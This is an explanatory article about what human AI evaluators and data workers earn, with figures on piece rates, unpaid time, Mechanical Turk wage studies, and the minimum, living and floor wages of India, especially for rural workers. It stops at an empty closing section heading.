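# Fair pay for the people who evaluate AI: wage standards, ethically sourced datasets and rural workers in India

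## What AI evaluation work is and who does it

AI evaluation work is paid human judgement of what AI systems produce. A person might pick the better of two chatbot answers, score a machine translation, or try to get a model to give dangerous instructions so that its developers can fix the weakness. Developers use these judgements to train a system further and to find out whether a new version is better than the old one. They rarely employ the evaluators themselves, most of whom work through an online platform or an outsourcing company, often for a set price per task. Evaluators work in places as far apart as California, Nairobi and the villages of southern India. Some earn several hundred dollars an hour and others a few dollars a day. Technology companies, unions and labour researchers now disagree about what evaluators should earn. A few organisations are built around their own view of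 fair pay, including Karya, an Indian nonprofit that offers villagers work on their phones and advertises about $5 an hour.

Evaluation is one part of *data work*, the paid human work of creating, labelling, checking or judging the data that developers use to build or test AI systems. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes the usual order. Workers first collect and clean text, recordings, images and video. Annotators then add information, such as the mood of a sentence, the outline of a pedestrian or the transcript of a voice clip. Developers train a model on the result, and evaluators check its output for accuracy, safety and coherence. The model's performance drifts when it is used in new situations, so evaluators have to check it again. This is why Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), in *Development of AI*, describe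 the process as a loop.

An *evaluation task* is data work in which a person judges the output of an AI system. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, separate evaluation from labelling, where the worker describes existing data, and from production, where the worker writes or records something new. They also exclude studies of how people behave around algorithms, because the people in those studies are research subjects, not workers supplying an input to a model.

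Testing and training overlap because the same human judgment can be used for both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people first compare many pairs of answers and choose the better one in each. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the second model.

### Two tasks on a phone

In an invented example, a mother types in Hindi that her two-year-old has had diarrhoea since last night and asks what to give him. A developer has answers from two chatbots and wants to know which is better.

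In a *pairwise comparison*, an evaluation worker reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. For example, a worker in a small town opens an app and sees a question about treating a child with diarrhoea. The two answers are labelled A and B, and the app doesn't show which model wrote which. Answer A says to dissolve six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt in a litre of clean water, offer it in sips, and go to a clinic if the child becomes drowsy or stops drinking. Its Hindi is stiff. Answer B is more conversational, but it advises holding back water until the diarrhoea stops, which is dangerous. The worker can choose "A is better", "B is better" or "no difference". She chooses A, and the next question loads.

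In a *direct assessment*, the worker scores one answer against set criteria. This time she sees the same mother's question with only answer B. She rates the advice 1 out of 5 for correctness and the Hindi 5 out of 5 for naturalness, and marks that following the advice could hurt someone.

Comparing two answers is quick and does not require workers to agree on what a score of 3 means. However, one answer wins even when both are bad, and the developer cannot tell from the worker's choice why it won. Direct assessment lets workers rate an answer's friendly tone separately from its harmful advice, but it takes longer and needs instructions clear enough that different workers use the scale in the same way.

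Both of these are *microtasks*, units of work that take seconds to minutes and that an intermediary assigns and pays for separately. Other evaluation tasks take longer. For example, a lawyer who marks a model's analysis of a contract may need an hour or more for one item.

### From buyer to worker

The *buyer* is the company, laboratory or research group that pays for the data or the judgements. It usually pays an *intermediary*, which finds the workers, divides the job into tasks, checks the results and keeps part of the price. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone appeared to use 18. The true number is probably higher, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services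 they used and Silva had to rely on public sources. Workers often know even less about who is buying their work. Outlier, a platform belonging to the data company Scale AI, gives its clients and projects code names such as Jellyfish Rubrics, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews.

The intermediary's share is seldom public, but an account from Manu Chopra, a co-founder of Karya, gives a rough indication of how small the worker's share of the price can be. He told TIME in 2023 that some years earlier he had visited an annotation centre in Mumbai where the men said they made 30 rupees an hour, just under $0.40. He conservatively put the going rate for the data they were annotating at ten times that. Chopra now competes with such firms, and the difference also had to pay for rent, managers and checking,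 so his figure is weak evidence of their profit.

Buyers have most of the bargaining power in this chain. Silva found intermediaries that earned between 14 and 48 per cent of their revenue from a single client. Appen, a large Australian intermediary, earned about 30 per cent of its revenue from Google when Google ended their contract in 2024. A year earlier, US workers on the Google project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it was seeking efficiency, and the timing does not prove otherwise, but an intermediary that depends this much on one client has reason to hesitate before raising pay.

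Intermediaries come in roughly three kinds. *Open crowd platforms* are websites or apps where large numbers of people sign up, take tasks as they appear and work from wherever they are, usually as independent contractors. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, set the pattern. Software does most of the managing, including assigning tasks, timing them and closing accounts. *Outsourcing firms* bring workers together in offices, under team leaders, and generally pay them a wage. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) treats human versus algorithmic management as the important difference between the two. Workers in an office have colleagues to talk to and someone to complain to, but according to GIZ they also tend to have short contracts, rigid schedules and close surveillance.

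*Social enterprises* sell data work as the others do, but their stated purpose is to raise their workers' incomes, and they commit their surplus to that purpose. Karya is the main example here. The purpose can change, and it does not guarantee good pay. Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya, also began as an anti-poverty nonprofit and later became a business. TIME found that some of its workers on ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour.

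These categories overlap. GIZ lists Appen among the platforms, while Silva lists it among the outsourcing firms. A social enterprise can run an app or an office, so it differs from the other two more in its aims than in how it organises the work. ThePrint reports that many Indian annotation start-ups that began with offices have gone remote to save on space, so their workers are now at home, much like platform workers.

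### Payment by the piece

A *piece rate* is pay per completed task, however long the task takes. Crowd platforms usually pay this way. Office workers mostly earn a wage, but targets can make their pay resemble a piece rate. GIZ cites moderators and annotators whose bonuses made up 50 to 70 per cent of their pay, and who lost those bonuses when they fell below a performance threshold.

Paying by the task lets a buyer with 10,000 pairs of answers to compare know the bill in advance, without supervising anyone's hours. The buyer can also hire a thousand people for a weekend and none on Monday. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) compares data platforms to ride-hailing apps because both hire for single assignments and promise nothing afterwards. Workers can benefit too, since a fast worker earns more per hour and a parent can stop when a child wakes up. Some of the people AlgorithmWatch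 spoke to valued this freedom but complained about nearly everything else.

Under a piece rate, the worker bears the cost when a task turns out to be hard, whereas under hourly pay the employer does. If a comparison takes four minutes and the buyer assumed two, the worker's hourly earnings halve. Hourly pay with a time limit can have much the same effect. Workers at Outlier described tasks on which the rate dropped after an allotted time, and some projects had a further limit after which they got nothing. One US teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two faults. The teacher found only one and, as the time limit approached, risked getting no pay at all.

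Rejection is a second risk, and it follows partly from the first. Paying per task rewards speed, so buyers protect themselves by checking the work and refusing some of it. Silva writes that workers on crowd platforms get paid only if the client approves the result, and Hawkins and Mittelstadt note that researchers on Mechanical Turk could reject work for reasons the worker never learned. An Indian worker told AlgorithmWatch that they had spent around five hours a day for three days comparing two models' answers for Outlier. Their account showed about $20 to $30. They then received an email about a policy breach, Outlier suspended the account, and they were paid nothing. This is one person's story, and Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about wage theft. There is little evidence on how common such cases are. Half of the 30 Latin American annotators surveyed in *From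 Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently, but the sample is small and Mushro is affiliated with a data-labelling company.

Workers also risk getting no tasks. A language worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that emails announcing new tasks arrived at one in the morning and that all the tasks were gone by breakfast. A platform loses little by signing up more people than it can keep busy, because it does not pay them to wait. Advances in AI may be making the shortage of tasks worse. Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia for *An AI job boom*, and all of them reported less work over time, with the remaining tasks harder and slower. People paid by the task then have less work and, unless the price per task rises to match, earn less for each hour of it.

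### Why India matters

Foreign companies have long sent office work to India, and data work followed. GIZ points to the country's established outsourcing industry, widespread English and large supply of graduates. BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) describes outsourcing centres spreading beyond the big cities into smaller towns since the pandemic. An older report by the industry association NASSCOM, cited in FiftyTwo's *Human Touch*, found that over 80 per cent of annotation employees came from rural, semi-rural or underserved backgrounds.

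Nobody has a reliable count of data annotators. Cape Times' *Rural India Powers Global AI Models* cites an estimate by the company Scry AI that at least 200,000 annotators work in villages and small towns, making up roughly half of the world's data-labelling workforce. The 200,000 figure may be right, but the half share is hard to reconcile with Amazon's advertising, quoted by Silva, which offers access to more than 500,000 contractors through Mechanical Turk alone. Perhaps Scry AI counts only people who label data full-time.

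India's languages also make it important to AI evaluation. The country has 22 official languages and, by TIME's count, at least 780 more. About 60 million people speak Kannada, but in 2023 Wikipedia had only about 30,000 articles in it, compared with 6 million in English. Developers can gather English text from the internet, but for Kannada they have to pay people to produce text and speech. They then need Kannada speakers to judge whether the model's answers are correct and sound natural, so they cannot move the work to cheaper workers elsewhere who don't speak the language.

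Villagers can do this work where they live. Mobile data in India is among the cheapest in the world, and even poor rural households commonly have a smartphone and a bank account, so an intermediary needs no office and can pay small sums within hours. Rural wages are also low. TIME reported that a 21-year-old student in Karnataka earned 350 rupees, about $4, for a day of labour in the fields. When wages are this low, a sum that is small for a buyer can noticeably raise a household's monthly income, but a buyer can also pay very badly and still find workers.

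### What the work pays

Buyers pay the highest rates for professional knowledge. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from late 2025, reports that the data company Surge AI offered start-up chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and $120 for software engineers. These are advertised rates, and Yang's interviewees described such tasks as rare and difficult to get.

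Pay depends on the platform about as much as on the profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, compared median advertised rates on 4 December 2026 for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents. Surge AI offered $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. Fortune (2026) found that listings from a single recruiter, Mercor, offered $10 an hour for bilingual experts and up to $150 for finance experts.

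General work pays far less, even in rich countries. In a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers, published in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, median pay was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which works out to $22,620 a year. A union helped run the survey. Its figures are based on what workers reported earning, so they are a better guide to income than job advertisements.

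Pay in India also varies widely. Mint's *Meet Indian experts training AI models* (2025) reports that part-time clinical annotation pays 900 to 1,500 rupees an hour (roughly $10 to $17). According to Business Today's *Rs250 an hour to train AI* (2026), a woman in Chennai earns about 250 rupees an hour (a little under $3) for filming herself doing housework to train robots, though this is data collection, not evaluation. Employees of NextWealth, an outsourcing firm with offices in small towns, earn $275 to $550 a month, according to The Star's *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026), or about $1.40 to $2.75 an hour assuming eight hours a day and 25 days a month. Some of Yang's interviewees earned A$6 (about US$4) a day or less for drawing boxes around objects in images or annotating audio.

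One hour at the attorney's rate is thus about a month's salary at NextWealth. Much of that gap exists because few people can do the attorney's task. Location also explains a good deal of it. The clearest evidence comes from two 2023 press reports that GIZ compares: contractors in the United States earned around $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya earned under $2 an hour for similar work for the same company.

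## How a price per task becomes an hourly wage

Nobody can judge a price of 20 cents per comparison without knowing how long a comparison takes and what else the worker has to do to get one. The *effective hourly wage* is what a worker receives after costs, divided by all the hours she spends on the work:

> effective hourly wage = (accepted tasks × piece rate + bonuses − fees and costs) ÷ (paid time + unpaid time)

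The top of the fraction counts pay only for accepted tasks, because a rejected task usually earns nothing. Fees and costs include withdrawal charges, losses on currency exchange and the worker's own mobile data. In the bottom of the fraction, paid time is the time the worker spends on tasks that the buyer accepts. Unpaid time is everything else the work requires: searching for tasks, waiting for new ones to appear, training, taking qualification tests, and doing tasks that the buyer rejects or that run past their time limit. An employer would normally pay an employee for most of this time. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AlgorithmWatch that platform workers mostly train themselves, in their own time and at their own expense.

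### An invented week

Suppose a buyer pays $0.20 per pairwise comparison, estimates that each takes two minutes, and advertises the work at $6 an hour. A new worker does 180 comparisons in her first week at the expected speed, and the buyer rejects 18 of them.

| | Money | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 162 accepted comparisons | $32.40 | 5.4 |
| 18 rejected comparisons | $0 | 0.6 |
| Searching and waiting | $0 | 2.5 |
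| Training | $0 | 1.0 |
| Qualification test | $0 | 0.5 |
| Bonus | $1.00 | – |
| Withdrawal fee and mobile data | −$2.40 | – |
| Total | $31.00 | 10.0 |

She earns $3.10 an hour, about half the advertised rate, even though the buyer's estimate of two minutes was correct. Most of the loss comes from the unpaid hours. If the buyer had accepted everything and she had paid no fees, she would still have made only $3.70 an hour. In a second week without the training and the test, she would earn $3.65 an hour for the same work, so a one-week project pays less per hour than one that lasts for months at the same piece rate.

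### Measurements on Mechanical Turk

The largest set of real figures comes from Mechanical Turk and predates the current wave of chatbots. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) draws on logs from a browser plugin that showed workers their hourly rates. The logs covered 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. For each task, the plugin recorded the price, when the worker accepted the task, and when the worker submitted it or returned it unfinished.

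The simplest calculation divides a worker's earnings by the total time between accepting tasks and submitting or returning them. By this method, the median wage was $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only about 4 per cent of workers made more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. But workers often accept several tasks at once to stop others taking them, so this method counts some minutes more than once. When Hara and colleagues merged overlapping tasks, the median rose to $2.11. When they also counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks as work, it was $1.99.

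Workers returned 13 per cent of tasks, and the unpaid time they spent on them took up 45,778 of the 143,981 logged hours, or nearly a third. I would be cautious about that share because a small number of very long tasks account for most of the returned hours. Half of the returned tasks lasted under 29 seconds, but the mean was over six minutes.

The plugin did not record mouse movements or keystrokes, and Hara and colleagues apparently dropped the longest submitted tasks but not the longest returned ones. Some of the hours recorded for returned tasks may therefore come from tasks that people had left open and forgotten.

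Rejected work cost far less. The outcome is known for about 30 per cent of tasks, and buyers rejected 0.6 per cent of those. The 10 per cent rejection rate in the invented week is much higher. But a low approval rate can shut a worker out of future tasks, so some workers probably return tasks they fear will be rejected, and the loss is then counted under returned work.

Hara and colleagues also found that the average buyer paid $11.58 an hour, far more than the median wage of under $2. The average is higher partly because it leaves out returned tasks and gives a buyer who posted one task the same weight as the buyer who posted 405,709. A few high-paying buyers also raise the average; the median buyer paid $4.57.

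*Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) avoided the problem of forgotten tasks by counting time only while a worker was typing, clicking, scrolling or moving the mouse. Its plugin tracked 100 workers for a week as they completed 40,903 tasks. The median wage was $3.76 an hour for time on paid tasks and $2.83 when unpaid time was included. On a typical day, a worker spent 67 minutes on paid tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid activities. Nearly everyone checked their earnings dashboard and searched for tasks, and 92 per cent started tasks and then returned them. More than a third worked on tasks that ran out of time and paid nothing. The workers who lost most this way had often reserved more tasks than they could get to.

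These figures probably understate the unpaid time. Toxtli and colleagues left out breaks and reading instructions, because researchers disagree about how to classify them, and the plugin tracked unpaid activity only on Mechanical Turk's own pages. Participants in India spent 45 per cent of their time on unpaid activity, compared with 23 per cent in the United States, but with about 40 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies relied on volunteers, and experienced workers with high earnings may have had little reason to install a plugin. Still, two different methods gave estimates of typical pay of roughly $2 to $3 an hour.

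### More recent figures

Newer measurements come mostly from surveys. In the 2025 survey by the Communications Workers of America, 66 per cent of US data workers said they spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. At the median of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the wage to about $13.60 an hour, and eight reduce it to about $11.75.

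AlgorithmWatch quotes a 2022 study of workers in the Global South in which 34 per cent of working time was unpaid (7.8 of 22.7 hours a week), almost the same share as Toxtli and colleagues found. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a lower estimate of 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, or 23 per cent of working time. As a rough rule, a reader can take a quarter to a third off any hourly rate that covers only time on task.

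Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed several hundred platform workers for *Data Work in Egypt* and found average earnings of $1.22 an hour and $58.76 a month. The hourly figure is close to monthly earnings divided by all time on the platforms, so it seems to include unpaid time online. Withdrawing the money was also a problem. One respondent described waiting 39 days for an intermediary to release payments to PayPal, then until the start of the next month for the money to reach a card. The card cost 120 Egyptian pounds (about $2.50), or two hours' earnings at the average rate. Nearly half of those who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month, so a fixed charge like this matters a good deal to them.

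Researchers who build datasets still commonly report task time alone. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical question answering in Bangla, paid physicians 5 taka per rating. At about a minute per rating, that is 300 taka an hour, or roughly $2.50. The physicians also wrote reference answers at a higher rate, and their combined pay was 4 to 30 per cent more than a newly hired government doctor earns. Ratings alone would have paid about 13 per cent less than the government doctor's pay. With tasks this short, small errors in the time estimate matter. If a rating takes 75 seconds instead of 60, the hourly rate falls to 240 taka.

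### Estimating how long a task takes

To set a piece rate, a buyer multiplies the target wage by the time a task takes. At $6 an hour, a two-minute task should pay $0.20. But suppose nine workers take two minutes and a tenth takes twelve. The median time is two minutes, which gives a price of $0.20, and the mean is three minutes, which gives $0.30. The ten tasks take 30 minutes in all, so the group earns $6 an hour at $0.30 each and $4 an hour at $0.20.

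The mean is the safer choice if the tenth worker was working the whole time, but the median is closer to the truth if she took a break. Real task times are similarly skewed. In Hara and colleagues' logs, which mix many kinds of task, the median time for a submitted task was 41 seconds and the mean was 117 seconds.

At either price, the slow worker earns well below $6 an hour. Whether slow workers should earn that much depends on what fair pay means. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) distinguish paying equally for equal output from paying for working time, and point out that time matters most to people who live on these earnings. A buyer may reasonably object to paying more for the same comparison because one person was slower, but that person may have been more careful or had an older phone.

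Buyers' own estimates are a separate source of error. People who design a task already know the instructions, have usually seen the difficult cases, and do not risk losing pay over a mistake. For *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), the researchers first tried ten tasks themselves and set a price of $0.20, which they expected to yield $8 an hour. In a test batch, people without prior context took longer. The researchers changed the payment and expected $8.86 an hour, but the median in the full batch was $7.48. They counted this as a success because it was above the federal minimum of $7.25. Because the median was so close to the minimum and variation between tasks was large, a substantial share of tasks probably paid less than the minimum.

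Workers can also earn more than estimated. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, aimed to pay $12 an hour for two tasks. Workers who reviewed the tasks on a public site reported earning between $7.88 and $14.59 an hour for the first and between $22.15 and $50.53 for the second.

Some buyers never time the workers they pay. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) aimed for $10 an hour and calculated task times from an average reading speed of 250 words a minute. It then checked the result against the speed of its own expert and of workers in an earlier study. Both checks suggested pay above $10, but neither used the times of the people doing this job. *Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022) paid $1 for writing two alternative endings to a story, assuming this took less than five minutes, but its instructions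 recommended spending five to ten. A worker who took the full ten minutes would have made $6 an hour, half the intended $12.

Such estimates are often the only pay figures that readers see. Hawkins and Mittelstadt report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, uses a checklist to ask researchers for the "estimated hourly wage". An honest estimate can still be far from what workers earned.

### Qualifying for better tasks

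Even an accurate price does not help a worker who cannot get the task. Many buyers on Mechanical Turk accept only workers who have completed a certain number of approved tasks. Kummerfeld reviewed Amazon's advice to buyers, worker forums and course materials, and found that 5,000 was a common requirement. In Hara and colleagues' data, tasks with such a requirement paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 across all tasks. A newcomer therefore has to do thousands of other tasks, many of them badly paid, before reaching the better-paid ones.

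How long this takes is uncertain. Workers in the Reddit threads that Kummerfeld found reported needing between a month and a year, with a median of 2.25 months. He calls this full-time effort in the paper's abstract, but his calculation assumes 20 hours a week, or almost 200 hours in total. The estimate is also based on only a few posts by people who reached 5,000, and it leaves out anyone who gave up.

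Kummerfeld then tested whether the requirement was necessary. He divided workers into 15 groups according to how many approved tasks they had and what share of their work buyers had approved. Each group had about 15 people per task. One task was to find every mention of two particular people or things in a document, and the other was to score how positive or negative short texts were. He concluded that buyers could lower the threshold to 2,500 approved tasks without much loss of quality. But workers with approval rates below 99 per cent did consistently worse. The drawback of keeping the 99 per cent requirement is that someone who has submitted 100 tasks can have only one rejected, fairly or not, and still qualify.

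Ashida and Sugawara followed one of Kummerfeld's suggestions and opened a short version of their task to anyone, whatever their record. They then invited those who did well to the main job. This spares newcomers the months of earlier tasks, but if the buyer doesn't pay for the trial, those who fail it have worked for nothing.

### Pilots, top-ups and the Fair Work script

A timed pilot is the simplest way to improve an estimate. The buyer recruits a small group from the same pool as the eventual workers, gives them the full instructions and a realistic mix of easy and hard items, and records how long they take, including reading time. The buyer then sets the price from those times and checks it again once the main batch is running. The estimate can still be wrong, because the first people to take a new task may be unusually quick, and workers who know their times will set the price have a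 reason to slow down. A buyer who wants a low price can also choose easy items or use the median when a few people took much longer.

According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), Prolific requires buyers to state how long a task will take and offer a minimum payment based on an hourly rate, whereas buyers on Mechanical Turk and Toloka only set a price per task. Prolific's rule protects workers only if the buyer does not understate the time. A buyer who states four minutes for a six-minute task cuts the hourly wage by a third.

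Buyers can correct the price afterwards with top-up bonuses. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic raised rates for Mechanical Turk workers when tasks took longer and often paid bonuses to those who ran into technical problems. This works when the buyer pays attention and wants to pay fairly. Workers cannot rely on a bonus when they choose a task, because the buyer decides on it later. If bonuses depend only on recorded time, a worker can also raise her pay by leaving the task open.

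A buyer can reduce the pay lost to rejection in a similar way. In *CrossNews-UA* (2025), workers were offered $0.26 for each pair of news articles they compared. When the automatic check, a majority vote, rejected an answer, the worker still received $0.15 if her comments were valid and followed the instructions. She could also appeal. Partial payment makes sense because a majority vote will sometimes reject the only correct answer. But someone has to read the comments, and a worker could learn to write plausible ones without reading the articles carefully.

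Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein (2019), in *Fair Work*, automated the top-up for Mechanical Turk. (Fairwork, a project that rates platforms, is unrelated.) The script works as follows:

1. The buyer adds one line of code to the task page.
2. The script asks workers how long the task took them.
3. It combines their answers into one estimate of the task time.
4. If the piece rate is too low for that time, it pays the difference as a bonus, up to a minimum wage.

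For example, if the target is $6 an hour and workers' answers suggest that a $0.20 task takes three minutes, the task should have paid $0.30. Each worker then gets another $0.10, so the buyer no longer has to guess the right price in advance.

Whiting and colleagues found that the script estimated payments more accurately than buyers did, and that the times workers reported were close to those observed from their behaviour. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) warns that workers tend to overestimate their time. A modest overestimate may do no harm, since it makes up for some of the unpaid time that nobody asks about. But a group of workers could agree to report much longer times, and combining their answers would not correct this if most of them exaggerated. Slow workers also get the same bonus as fast ones, so their pay can remain below the minimum.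 Buyers choose whether to install the script, so the worst payers are the least likely to use it.

Pilots and top-ups usually count only time on the task, leaving out time spent searching, waiting and doing earlier qualification work. To cover those hours, the buyer has to raise the price further. If a third of a worker's time is unpaid, she needs $9 per hour on task to earn $6 per hour including the unpaid time, before fees and rejections.

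## Minimum wage, living wage and other measures of fair pay

A buyer who knows how long a task takes still has to choose a fair hourly rate. Companies, unions and researchers use at least five standards to set one. For a worker in an Indian village, these standards give hourly rates from about 70 US cents to $15, so the choice of standard usually affects pay far more than errors in timing the task.

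### Five standards

The *worker's legal minimum wage* is the least an employer can legally pay an employee for that type of work in that place. The government sets and publishes it. Local employers have to meet it, so a foreign buyer that pays less is undercutting them. But platforms usually treat data workers as independent contractors, whom minimum-wage laws generally don't cover. A buyer that wants to respect the minimum anyway has to guess which rate applies. Indian rates rise with skill, and a worker who compares two answers about a sick child might count as unskilled, because she needs no training, or as skilled, because a wrong choice could hurt someone.

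The *worker's living wage* starts from what a family needs. It is the pay for a normal working week that lets a worker and her family live decently where they are, including food, housing, schooling, health care and a little for emergencies:

> hourly living wage = monthly cost of a decent life for a typical family ÷ (full-time earners in the family × monthly hours of a full-time job)

Unlike the legal minimum, a living wage doesn't fall when a government is slow to act or workers are desperate. But every part of it is an estimate, and assuming two earners instead of one halves the result. The formula also uses a typical family, so if a student who lives with his parents and a widow with three children do the same evaluation work, both get the same rate, which is more than he needs and less than she needs. An hourly living wage is also enough to live on only for people who can get full-time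 hours, and few platform workers can.

Some buyers apply the *buyer's minimum wage*, paying every worker at least the legal minimum where the buyer is located. US researchers often aim for the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour. The argument for this standard is that a company shouldn't escape its own society's limit on low pay by sending the job abroad. But if a US company and a charity in Bengaluru each bought an hour of the same Kannada evaluation from the same woman, the company would owe her $7.25 and the charity a little over $1. It can also be unclear which minimum applies within one country, since California's in 2026 was $16.90, more than twice the federal one.

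*Equal pay for equal work* means that people who do the same task to the same quality earn the same rate, wherever they live. Many people find the gap between US and Kenyan contractors on ChatGPT (around $15 an hour against under $2) unfair because the buyer gets the same thing from both. But equal pay can create odd gaps inside a poor country. At $15 an hour, an Indian villager comparing chatbot answers would earn about six times as much as the physicians who rated medical answers in Bangla for *BanTMedQA*. A buyer could also comply by cutting everyone's pay to $2, or by hiring only in rich countries once workers elsewhere cost the same.

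A *purchasing-power adjustment* tries to equalise what pay can buy. It takes a wage from one place and converts it using local prices instead of the market exchange rate:

> adjusted wage in rupees = US wage in dollars × rupees needed to buy in India what $1 buys in the United States

By the World Bank's recent estimates, the purchasing power parity rate is about 20 rupees to the dollar, while the market rate in April 2026 was about 93. Adjusted for purchasing power, a US wage of $15 becomes 300 rupees, which costs the buyer only $3.23 at the market rate. The worker can live about as well on it as an American on $15, at least by average prices. But the buyer keeps the other $11.77, and the worker still pays something close to world prices for a phone or a laptop. The adjustment also doesn't show whether the original $15 was fair.

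### Minimum wages in India

In India, the central government sets minimum wage rates for the *central sphere*, which includes railways, mines, oilfields and banks, and states set the rest. A private data company in a village would normally fall under its state's rates.

From 1 April 2026, India's central-sphere minimum wages range from 478 rupees ($5.14) to 1,098 rupees a day, according to Bloomberg Tax's *India Updates Central Sphere Minimum Wages April 1, 2026* (2026). The rate depends on the type of work and the place. SCC Online's *Revised Variable Dearness Allowance Rates* lists three areas: the big metropolitan regions, other large cities and state capitals, and everywhere else.

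State rates vary just as much. Madhya Pradesh's minimum wage for April to September 2026 is 478 rupees a day for unskilled workers and 645 for highly skilled ones, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Revision of Minimum Wages in Madhya Pradesh* (2026). Karnataka, where Karya has its headquarters, raised its minimum wages by 60 per cent in May 2026, according to Telangana Today's *Karnataka govt hikes minimum wages by 60 per cent* (2026). SightsIn Plus gives the new unskilled minimum as 19,300 rupees a month in rural and semi-urban areas and 23,376 in Bengaluru. Over the usual 26 working days a month, the rural rate is about 742 rupees a day.

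India Briefing's *Karnataka Minimum Wage Overhaul* gives a higher rural figure, 21,251 rupees. The two sources differ by almost exactly 10 per cent wherever they overlap, which is also the gap between neighbouring zones in India Briefing's table, so one source has probably put the rates in the wrong zone. The calculations below use the lower figure.

The Karnataka rates may not last. The state based them on a law that the new national wage code had already replaced, and DLA Piper expects further scrutiny by the courts, in *Karnataka introduces major minimum wage reforms despite ongoing legal uncertainty*. In September the state's High Court sent a challenge by employers to a larger bench but declined to give them interim relief, according to James (2026), in *Karnataka High Court Refers Employers' Challenge To Minimum Wage Hike*. In October the same court ruled that a state using one of the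 old law's routes for setting wages must publish its proposed wages before setting them, even if it has met employers and unions, according to Gangajaliwale (2026), in *Stakeholder Meetings Can't Substitute Mandatory Publication Of Notification Inviting Objections*.

### The national floor

A *floor wage* is a level below which no state may set its minimum wage. India has had a non-binding version since the 1990s, and Free Press Journal's *Govt Steps Up Efforts To Determine National Floor Wage Rate* reports that some states set minimums below it. The Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Final Report on Floor Wages and Its Implementation* (2024), a written answer to parliament, gives the official rate as 176 rupees a day since June 2017, though Trading Economics' *Minimum Wages* lists 178.

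The new wage code makes the floor binding. The government published the final rules on 8 May 2026 and, on 21 July, set up the board that advises on the rate. By early December, the government had apparently not announced a rate. Under the rules, the floor has to reflect minimum living standards, including food, clothing and housing, but PRS Legislative Research points out that the rules have no method for calculating it. An earlier draft had a detailed formula for minimum wages, with amounts for calories, rent and fuel. According to Outlook Business' *Centre Clears Labour Code Rules*, critics fear that removing the formula will lead to lower minimum wages and larger gaps between states.

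Tapan Sen of the union federation CITU told Business Standard (*Wage Code*, 2026) that a national wage floor below a state's existing minimum could benefit employers. India's wage code does not let states cut their minimums to match the floor, but Policy Circle's *Binding national floor wage may still fail India's workers* argues that a low floor could hold back later increases because employers may come to treat it as an adequate wage.

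### The rural job guarantee

The government also pays wages directly, through a scheme that guarantees unskilled manual work to rural households. Its rates show what a villager could earn elsewhere if the work is available, though they are not minimum wages for private employers. In July 2026 a new scheme replaced the old one and raised the guarantee from 100 to 125 days a year per household. Outlook Business reports that the lowest daily rate rose from 241 to 300 rupees and the average from 298.8 to 327.4. The rate is 300 rupees in most states and 382 in Karnataka, according to the Ministry of Rural Development's schedule (2026).

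The government pays a villager in Karnataka about half of what the state now requires private employers to pay an unskilled worker, so a comparison with "the minimum wage" can give very different results depending on which official figure a writer uses.

### What a rural family needs

The nearest thing to an official living-wage estimate comes from an expert committee chaired by the economist Anoop Satpathy. In 2019 it recommended a national minimum of 375 rupees a day at July 2018 prices, or between 342 and 447 depending on the region. The committee based these figures on the cost of food and other basics for a worker's family of 3.6 *consumption units*, where an adult counts as one unit and a child as less than one.

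Small changes in the assumptions can change the wage considerably. India's 1957 formula used three units per family and 2,700 calories a day for each. According to PRS Legislative Research, the 2019 committee raised the number of units because survey data showed larger families, and lowered the calories to 2,400 because fewer people did heavy work. If costs rise in proportion to family size, going back to three units would cut the wage from 375 rupees to about 313.

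If prices have risen by 4 to 5 per cent a year since July 2018, the committee's figure comes to roughly 510 to 555 rupees a day in mid-2026, or 64 to 69 rupees an hour. This is probably low for a living wage, because the committee was costing a minimum and not a decent life with some savings. But it also assumed that one earner supports the family, and many rural households have two. A rural living wage could plausibly be some way above or below this range, but $5 an hour is more than four times the top of it.

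### "Twenty times the minimum wage"

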